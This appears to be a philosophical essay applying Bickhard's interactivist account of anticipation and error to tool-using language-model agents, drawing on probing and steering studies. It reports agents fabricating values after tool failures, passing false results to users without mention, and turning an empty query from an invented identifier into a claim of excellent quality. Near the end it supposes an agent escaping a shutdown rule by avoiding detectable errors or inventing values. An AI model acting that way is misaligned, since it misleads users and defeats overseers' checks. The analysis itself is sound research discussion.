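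After a false result, the agents often made more tool calls, and in their written reasoning they sometimes questioned the result or stated the right answer. They still passed the false result on to the user and rarely mentioned the conflict. The extra calls and the doubts meet the condition that a mismatch changes later processing, but they do not show when the agent formed the expectation. It may have predicted the result before the call, or it may only have compared the result with its general knowledge afterwards, as a person can notice an error in a newspaper without having predicted what it would print.

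Sometimes a tool returns no usable value and the agent supplies one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often this happens for different kinds of failure and four different prompts:

| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent asserted a value |
|---|---|
| Reported success, but withheld the value for lack of permission | 30.2–46.5% |
| Reported success, but the value was corrupted | 16.3–24.4% |
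| Reported success, with an empty result | 4.7–8.1% |
| Reported a server error or a timeout | 0–1.2% |

An invented value might be the result that the agent had anticipated. The agent would then have a state specific to the outcome but fail to respond when the outcome did not occur. A simpler explanation is that the model writes whatever value fits the rest of its answer. The same study found the highest overall rate under the prompt with the firmest demand for a final answer, which favours the simpler explanation. Both may be true in different cases.

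Researchers also need a reliable way to tell when an agent has made something up. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models classified agents' behaviour, and their agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.91 when they instead checked the agents' answers against the known truth. The paper also reports that a second model can reduce fabrication by checking structured tool output. The combined system responds better to missing results, but the check does not depend on what the agent had anticipated.

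A failed call can also look like a successful one. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked an agent about faults at a factory's bonding station. The agent invented an identifier for the station, and the database returned no rows. The agent took this to mean the station had no faults and reported its quality as excellent. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

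This resembles the frog that swallows a pebble. The agent could accept an empty table as an outcome, so the result conflicts with no expectation. The call has succeeded if *O* contains "an answer to the query", but it has failed if *O* contains only "the fault records of this station". To discover that failure, the agent would need a further check, such as looking up the station's identifier, because the empty table does not reveal it.

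### Looking for expectations inside the model

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether an agent formed an expectation before its call, so researchers have also examined the network's internal activity, often by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from that activity. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trains probes to tell correct tool calls from incorrect ones, using the activity at the last token of the call. This is a suitable point to examine because the model has finished specifying the action but has not yet received the result. However, whether a call is correct does not determine whether its result matches what the model predicted.

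In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs in which two models tried to repair software. They trained probes to predict whether the current version of a program would pass its tests. The best probes ranked a passing program above a failing one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the figure fell to 50%, so the probes were not simply finding patterns in noise.

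Other probes were meant to predict whether the program would pass at a later step, which could depend on edits the agent had not yet made. For one model, the score fell from about 0.77 or 0.82 to about 0.55 or 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, depending on the set of tasks. Silva and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that coding agents anticipate their future programs.

There are two other explanations for the scores. A typical run contained only two edits, and the researchers kept the same label for a program until the next edit, so a probe that detected only the program's present state would often be right about its state 25 steps later. The network's activity might also indicate that a task is easy, which would help a probe however many steps ahead it predicts and would explain why the scores remained slightly above chance even at 50 steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level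 Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the second explanation by comparing runs of the same task, so that a probe cannot use difficulty to tell successful runs from failed ones.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present. Silva and colleagues say they have not shown that agents use it to choose actions. Showing that agents use it would require intervening on the activity.

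Some interventions change what an agent does. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that probes can detect whether a model will call a tool before it writes any visible reasoning. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the corresponding direction, some models made calls they would otherwise have avoided, or the reverse. Pushing it in an unrelated direction never had this effect. By contrast, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that pushing in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. The researchers knew of no direction that would reliably steer their model, so their method may have been too weak to detect an effect.

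These studies concern which action the model will take, not what it expects the action to produce. Evidence that models plan their own words has a similar limit. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude settles on the last word of a line of verse before it writes the words leading up to it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) looks for signs of upcoming events in stories that models are writing. Its researchers could steer the kinds of events that followed in one model, but not in another. A model can produce a planned rhyme just by continuing to write, but planning does not make a missing file exist. A state that anticipates the file's contents can therefore turn out to be false in a way that the planned rhyme cannot.

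In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) come closest to showing that surprise itself affects a model. They found internal activity that tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous predictions. Pushing this activity towards high surprise made the model's next-token predictions less certain, and pushing it towards low surprise had the opposite effect.

G. and Lindsey also used a measure that distinguishes the error message from the serial number. It is the actual surprise minus the average surprise implied by the model's probabilities, divided by that average. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the file's contents and 0.05 to an error, the average surprise is 0.29 bits and the error's surprise is 4.32 bits, so the error scores (4.32 − 0.29)/0.29, or about 14. Each random digit scores 0 because its surprise, 3.3 bits, equals the average. G.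 and Lindsey found that the model's uncertainty about the next token increased roughly in line with this score.

The result shows that a mismatch can change what a model computes next, at least in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It does not show that the model has an expectation about a whole tool result, because the measure concerns one token at a time. G. and Lindsey did not test tool output, and they note that agents constantly switch between their own text and text from elsewhere.

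In another experiment, they asked the same model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. They found that the model stored its choice of topic at the position of the question. When they replaced this stored choice with information from a question about haggis, the model wrongly reported that someone else had started its answer. The same intervention worked at some point in all eight subjects they tried. The model can therefore compare a stored intention with the text that follows, but it did so only when it had to report on its answer, and the comparison depended on different activity from the general response to surprise. An agent could in principle compare an expected tool result with the actual one in the same way.

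### Text prediction or a guide to action

On one reading, a language model only predicts text, some of which is tool output. Developers mask tool results when training agents, and the agents become much better at choosing commands without becoming better at predicting the replies. The predictions also don't depend on who is acting. Shrivastava and colleagues measured them on commands that another model had written, so the network was predicting a transcript, much as Tam-Tam predicted another person's taps. Agents respond to the word "error" but accept a plausible falsehood, as expected if they mostly react to what the text contains.

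On the other reading, the model has a conditional expectation that guides what it does. Its probabilities for the reply depend on the command, and good predictions must account for earlier commands that changed the files. People can also predict the results of someone else's commands, so the model's ability to do this is no objection. Training on results often improves the agent's choices, even without rewards. Agents also make extra calls after suspicious results, which would be odd if nothing in them registered a mismatch.

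Both readings fit most of the evidence because they differ about the middle of the process. They agree that the network can predict a result and that it selects a command, but only the second makes the selection depend on the prediction. An experiment could separate them by changing what the model predicts without changing the text it has read. With the missing file, it might proceed as follows:

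1. Give the agent a choice between reading settings.txt and reading config.txt, and look for internal activity that affects the probability it gives to each possible reply.
2. Change this activity so that the model now predicts "file not found" for settings.txt, and check that its prediction for config.txt stays the same.
3. Make the same change before the model chooses. If the prediction guides the choice, the model should now read config.txt more often. If the predicted reply changes but the choice does not, the prediction plays no part in the selection.
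4. In a separate set of trials, run the test suggested for DreamerV3: keep the command and the reply the same, change only the earlier prediction, and see whether the agent's next action changes.

The last step matters because the same reply can indicate success or failure. An agent that wants to create settings.txt may first check that no such file exists, and then "file not found" is the result it needs. In ordinary use, the earlier text would also differ between the two cases, so the model could be responding to that difference rather than to a mismatch.

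The researchers would also have to rule out that they had changed the agent's goal or just made one filename less likely to appear. They could check by asking the agent to delete settings.txt if it exists, a task in which the right command depends on the file in a different way. They should also repeat the test with random changes of the same size. A negative result would be informative only if the second step had worked, because otherwise they might have altered the wrong activity.

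None of the studies above runs this whole experiment, although their methods cover much of it. A positive result would show that the agent meets all three functional conditions without being prompted to describe what it expects. The result would not decide between interactivism and its rivals. If altering the activity changed the predicted results of reading, deleting and listing settings.txt, a correspondence theorist could call that activity a belief that the file exists, while an interactivist could call it a web of anticipations, like a child's web for a toy block.

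## Whether a failed anticipation is an error for the system itself

An agent might meet all three functional conditions for anticipation and still not be wrong by any standard of its own when an anticipation fails. If it expects the contents of settings.txt and receives an error message, the result differs from what it expected, but a difference alone is not a mistake. The user, who wanted to know the port, can call it a mistake. Bickhard's account of living things is meant to explain how a failed anticipation can also be an error for the system itself.

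### Processes that need upkeep

Bickhard distinguishes two ways in which an organised process can last. An atom can last in isolation, and breaks apart only when something hits it with enough energy. A candle flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which temperatures and concentrations have evened out. It lasts only as long as something keeps it away from that state, so it goes out in a sealed jar.

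A process can be kept going entirely from outside. Chemists can sustain a reaction in a vat by pumping in fresh chemicals, and the reaction does nothing to run the pump. A candle flame helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax, vaporises it in the wick and keeps it hot enough to burn, and the rising air draws in oxygen and carries away waste gases. But the flame can only burn, so it has no other way to keep going if the wax runs out.

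A bacterium can switch from swimming to tumbling when swimming on would take it away from sugar. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

He defines an activity as serving a function for a far-from-equilibrium system if it helps keep the system going, as melting wax does for a flame. A part has a function if the rest of the system depends on it to serve that function. A failing heart therefore still has the function of pumping blood, even when it no longer serves it. This distinction provides the standard for malfunction that implicit definition lacks.

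Bickhard thinks Millikan's account of function, which appeals to past selection, is circular. Natural selection could favour the first kidneys only if filtering blood was already useful to the animals that had them, and he regards this usefulness as normative. A follower of Millikan can reply that selection needs no norm, only the fact that animals with better kidneys left more offspring. But a contribution to a system's upkeep is also just a fact. Dry wood helps a forest fire continue and rain helps end it, and it is not obvious why only the dry wood's contribution should set a standard.

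Bickhard says that contributions are normative relative to the stability they support, but he does not claim that stability is good in itself. He points out that a flame or a bacterium ceases to exist without such contributions, whereas an atom needs none. This makes the standard less arbitrary, since it depends on what the system is and not on what an observer wants from it. It still gives nobody a reason to care about the flame. Few people would say that a dying flame has made a mistake, so the standard is at most a starting point for explaining error.

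### From staying alive to being right

The argument from upkeep to error has six steps:

1. Some systems exist only as long as something keeps them far from equilibrium.
2. An activity serves a function for such a system if it helps to keep the system going.
3. An interaction serves this function in some environments and not in others, so a system that carries it out presupposes a suitable environment.
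4. A system that indicates an interaction is prepared for it to go a certain way, so the indication carries the same presupposition.
5. If the environment is unsuitable, the presupposition is false, and so is the indication.
6. The standard comes from the system's own existence, so the indication is false for the system and not only for an observer.

The fourth step is the weakest because it treats Bickhard's two requirements for truth as one. The first is that an interaction helps the system persist, and the second is that it ends in one of the outcomes in *O*. Within a few lines, Bickhard says first that activities are false to their nature when they fail to contribute to the system's upkeep, and then that they are false if they "do not proceed as anticipated".

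Either of these conditions can hold without the other. A well-fed frog that misses a fly is not harmed, although its strike did not go as indicated. A mouse may nibble poisoned cheese that tastes exactly as anticipated and die two days later.

The gap can also persist over a whole lifetime. Suppose a rabbit anticipates an attack whenever the grass rustles, and one rustle in a hundred is a fox. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and a rabbit that fails to run from a fox loses the equivalent of 1,000. Over a hundred rustles, a rabbit that always runs uses 100 units and one that never runs loses 1,000, so the rabbit does better with the anticipation even though it is false 99 times out of 100.

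An interactivist might repair the step by distinguishing between serving a function and having one. The frog can select well only if most of the interactions it marks as available really are. Its selection process therefore depends on accurate indications, much as circulation depends on the heart, so each indication has the function of being accurate. A harmless miss is then still a failure, just as a skipped heartbeat is a failure of the heart even if the patient feels nothing. Bickhard does not make this argument, but he says that an organism's activities contribute to its upkeep "in general", which suggests that he does not require every activity to do so.

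The repair works for the frog but not for the rabbit, which needs an alarm that rarely misses a fox, even if the alarm is usually wrong. If the false alarms are still false, something other than their usefulness must make them so. The obvious candidate is *O*, the set of outcomes the rabbit is prepared for. Upkeep could then explain why having anticipations matters to an animal, while *O* determines which of them are false. But a machine can also be prepared for a set of outcomes, so anyone who thinks machines cannot make errors of their own has to explain why such errors also require upkeep.

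### Why a machine might have differences but no errors

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, hold that nothing can be right or wrong for a system that has no stake in its own existence. Their main subject is consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism or something equivalent, and they use Bickhard's theory to explain where norms come from. They read him as saying that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, and incorrect otherwise. This reading settles the ambiguity in the fourth step, but it has the unwelcome implication that the mouse was wrong about the taste of the cheese.

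Following the mathematical biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, they accept that an economy or an AI network might count as anticipatory because it contains a predictive model. But it lacks closure, because outside agents build and repair the model, whereas a living system produces and repairs its own. On this view, a language-model agent could count as anticipatory without its failed anticipations being errors for the agent itself.

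Bishop and Nasuto think that neither a body nor living tissue is enough. They use "tin-can robot" for a robot that engineers build from manufactured parts, however good its sensors. They also discuss a robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but they report no evidence of independent agency. They conclude that neurons lose their significance when removed from the body that gave their activity a purpose. The experiment is weak support for this, because a small culture might simply have too few neurons or too little organisation for agency.

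*Stentor*, a single-celled organism, contracts when something touches it, but does so less often after repeated harmless touches. It learns by chemically altering its own receptors, so the same process that keeps the cell alive also does the learning. In a typical software agent, by contrast, the electricity supply, the stored network and the record of past failures are separate, and people maintain each of them from outside.

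However, Bishop and Nasuto also endorse Louie's claim that closure is all or nothing, which makes their requirement very demanding. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body did not make and cannot repair, yet she can still be wrong about what is in the fridge. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that her cells have the necessary closure and that the pacemaker is only an aid, but they would then need a principle for deciding which external parts a system may rely on. Bickhard's account is more flexible because it describes a graded hierarchy of autonomy that starts with systems as simple as a candle flame.

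Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar standard directly to language models. They say that an agent must meet three conditions:

- Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: what counts as good or bad for it follows from what it needs in order to continue.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its behaviour, which it adjusts according to those norms.

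They also allow for norms that do not come from metabolism. A person's habits can form a network that sustains itself, since acting on a habit strengthens it, and norms can arise from the identity that these habits create. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher can write an argument that is bad by her own standards, even though it does not endanger her life.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models lack individuality because people build and maintain them. They lack normativity because acting badly does not put them at risk of falling apart, and because engineers choose the loss that training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that software for memory, planning and tool use partly provides the third condition, because it lets the model's output shape what the model does next.

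As a further sign that norms are missing, they claim that models can find their mistakes when asked but never notice them otherwise. This is no longer convincing, because in the experiments with altered tool results, agents sometimes questioned a false result in their written reasoning without being asked to check it. The argument about where the standard comes from does not need this claim, since an agent might notice every failed call and still be applying a standard its developers gave it.

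### Why error detection might be enough

On the permissive view, a system can make errors of its own if it pursues a goal through interaction and can detect when an indicated interaction fails. Bickhard's 1993 paper seems to support this view, because it offers a framework "for building machines with genuine representation". The system it describes could be a fairly simple program.

The system has two strategies for reaching a goal, S120 and S137, and it uses S120 if an earlier interaction ended in state A. If S120 then fails to reach any of its final states, or gets stuck in an endless loop, the indication that it would work was false. The system can respond by switching to something else. Bickhard describes this as error "of the system, by the system, and for the system".

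The paper also distinguishes this from an instrumental error, in which S120 reaches one of its final states but the goal remains unsatisfied, as when opening the fridge reveals nothing to drink. The distinction is useful because it separates two things that the argument from upkeep tends to combine. It also explains the poisoned mouse without implying that the mouse was wrong about the taste. Eating the cheese went as indicated but did not serve the goal of staying alive.

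Bickhard admits that an error has very little effect in the simplest systems, perhaps only a switch to another strategy. He regards this as an advantage, since representation could then have begun in single cells. An error would have more effect if each failure also triggered learning by variation and selection, which would make the system a minimal learning system.

But the 1993 paper is less permissive than it first appears, because Bickhard also asks what makes something a goal or a failure. He denies that an observer decides this. He grounds function in persistence, as he does in 2009, and already uses the flame and recursive self-maintenance as examples. His 1995 book with Terveen likewise places representation in goal-directed interactive systems, so it does not follow that detecting mismatches is enough for a program to have representations.

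The 1993 account of function is nevertheless broader than the later one. Under it, a consequence is functional if it makes the pattern that produced it more likely to exist in future, either by preserving the present instance or by bringing about new ones. Successful tool calls might seem to qualify, because developers run more copies of agents that work. Bickhard would probably object that these copies depend on people's judgements, and he says that the functions of tools generally derive from their users. Yet wheat also spreads because farmers choose to plant it, and its roots still have a function of their own. Unlike tool calls, though, the roots help keep the individual plant alive whatever the farmer thinks of it.

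Defending the permissive view without appealing to persistence requires another way to avoid relying on an observer, and Bishop and Nasuto show why one is hard to find. They describe a logic gate that outputs 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", but "or" if 0 volts does. The point extends to a gate that outputs 5 volts only if its inputs differ. An output of 5 volts means a mismatch on one reading and no match to report on the other, so the label "error" seems to come from us.

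The defender can answer that the label does not matter, because the voltage has effects. If 5 volts makes a robot abandon its plan and try another, it functions as an error signal whatever anyone calls it. This shows that the robot's response does not depend on an observer, but not that the response is a correction. A robot that abandoned its plan whenever the plan was working would have an equally definite causal structure, and one needs a goal to say which of the two robots is miswired. On the permissive view, that goal can be whatever state the system keeps working towards across many different obstacles. By this standard, the second robot may simply have a strange goal, a consequence the strict view is designed to avoid.

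### Agents with something to regulate

The constructive position accepts that norms come from upkeep and proposes building machines that need upkeep. Such a machine would regulate variables its operation depends on, such as its energy or temperature. Engineers call this homeostatic control when the aim is to keep the variables within limits. An interoceptive agent senses these internal variables as well as its surroundings.

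The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early example, the homeostat, in the 1940s. It had four linked electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. If a needle strayed too far, the machine changed that unit's connections at random until all four needles settled. It could recover this way even after Ashby reversed some of its wiring. But Ashby chose where the needles had to stay, and the homeostat would have remained intact with them at their limits.

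Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in 2014. They defined an agent's drive as the distance between its internal state and an ideal state, and reward as the reduction in drive. Suppose an agent's ideal energy level is 100, and a meal adds 30. If its level is 60, the meal reduces the distance from 40 to 10, so the reward is 30. If its level is 95, the meal takes it to 125 and increases the distance from 5 to 25, so the reward is −20. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an agent gives less weight to later rewards, seeking this reward amounts to keeping its internal state close to the ideal over time.

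Unlike a fixed reward for food, this explains why the same outcome can be good for a hungry animal and bad for a full one. But it does not give the program a need for food. The energy level is a number in a simulation, and the learning algorithm would run just as well if that number fell to zero, unless the programmer had set the simulation to stop at that point.

In a 2022 paper, Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven reduced this separation. They trained neural networks to classify images of digits or clothing, and let the results affect how fast each network could learn, so recognising an image correctly helped the network protect its ability to function. When the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. A mistake in this system impairs the process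 that made it, which is closer to what Bickhard describes. Even so, the researchers wrote the rule that connects the images to the learning rate, and they could have deleted it without harming the network.

Physical robots can have needs that nobody can delete from the code. EcoBot-II, which researchers in Bristol built in the 2000s, got its electricity from bacteria that broke down food in its fuel cells, and it ran for 12 days on eight dead flies. Its successor, EcoBot-III, could also take in food and expel waste. These robots would stop if their food ran out. However, EcoBot-II moved towards light in short bursts whenever it had stored enough charge. It did not choose between actions by predicting their results, so it had nothing like an indication. Keramati and Gutkin's agents can compare predicted outcomes, but their need is only simulated.

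An engineer could combine these features in one robot, for instance by having it predict which route would lead to a charger before its battery ran down. By Bickhard's definition, recharging would serve a function for the robot's activity, because that activity is far from equilibrium and ends without power. But someone could recharge the robot a year after its battery ran down and it would continue as before, whereas a frog that had gone without energy for that long would be dead. The robot's continued existence therefore depends on recharging much less than its activity does. The dependence of its activity may be enough for some of its failed anticipations to be errors for the robot itself if autonomy comes in degrees, but it is not enough if autonomy is all-or-nothing.

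### A missing file and a threat of shutdown

The three positions disagree about the agent that tries to read settings.txt and receives the words "file not found". We assume for the sake of argument that it did anticipate the file's contents and used that anticipation to choose the command.

On the strict view of Bishop and Nasuto, and of Barandiaran and Almendros, the call has failed by the user's and developers' standards but not by the agent's. The agent's existence did not depend on reading the file, and it could have kept trying to read missing files forever without danger. On the permissive view, the failed call is an error for the agent if the mismatch leads it to try another way of reaching its goal, such as listing the folder. An agent that stores its failed predictions and uses them to correct later ones is even closer to the learning system in the 1993 paper. A constructive theorist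 would agree with the strict verdict on this agent but add that a different agent could be built for which the call did matter.

The same disagreement applies to training. When a network predicts a tool's reply badly and training adjusts it, the network and the training software together resemble Bickhard's minimal learning system. A permissive theorist can say the combined system has corrected an error. A strict theorist will reply that the loss measures what engineers want from the network, and that the network would persist unchanged on a disk if they stopped training it.

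Now suppose the harness shuts down the agent's process after three failed calls in a row. Successful calls then help keep the process running, so they seem to serve a function for it. Most individual failures still do no harm, because the next success resets the count. But the process will last about 51 calls on average if each call independently has a 30% chance of failing, and about 1,110 if the chance is 10%. Accurate anticipation could therefore contribute to the agent's persistence in general, as it does to the frog's.

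Whether this amounts to recursive self-maintenance depends on how the agent responds. If it can see the count and starts checking that files exist after two failures, it changes its activity to suit its situation, as the bacterium does. An agent without access to the count is at best like the candle flame, which either keeps going or goes out.

The strict theorist can still point out that the process needs successful calls only because of the rule. If somebody deleted the rule, the process would run just as well without any, whereas a frog would still have to eat even if somebody removed every hawk from its pond. Shutdown also leaves the model's stored numbers intact, and the user can start an identical process a moment later. The threat of shutdown gives the process a condition for continuing, but the process does not produce or repair anything it runs on.

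A stronger version would make the agent earn the money for its electricity and hardware through useful calls. Running a model always uses energy, so the agent would have this need whatever the harness specified, although somebody else could still choose to pay. The constructive theorist could regard this as a simple form of upkeep, though it would be closer to a business's than a bacterium's. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably say that the agent still fails their first condition, since other people would make the hardware and maintain the network.

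Either arrangement would also bring back the problem with the fourth step of Bickhard's argument. The harness counts only the failures it can detect, such as an error message. A database query with an invented identifier may return an empty table, which does not add to the count. An agent could then last longer by choosing calls that never produce an error message, or by making up a value instead of calling the tool. Its false anticipations would help it persist, while trying to read a missing file would bring it closer to shutdown. If truth required only that an anticipation help the system persist, the invented value would be correct.
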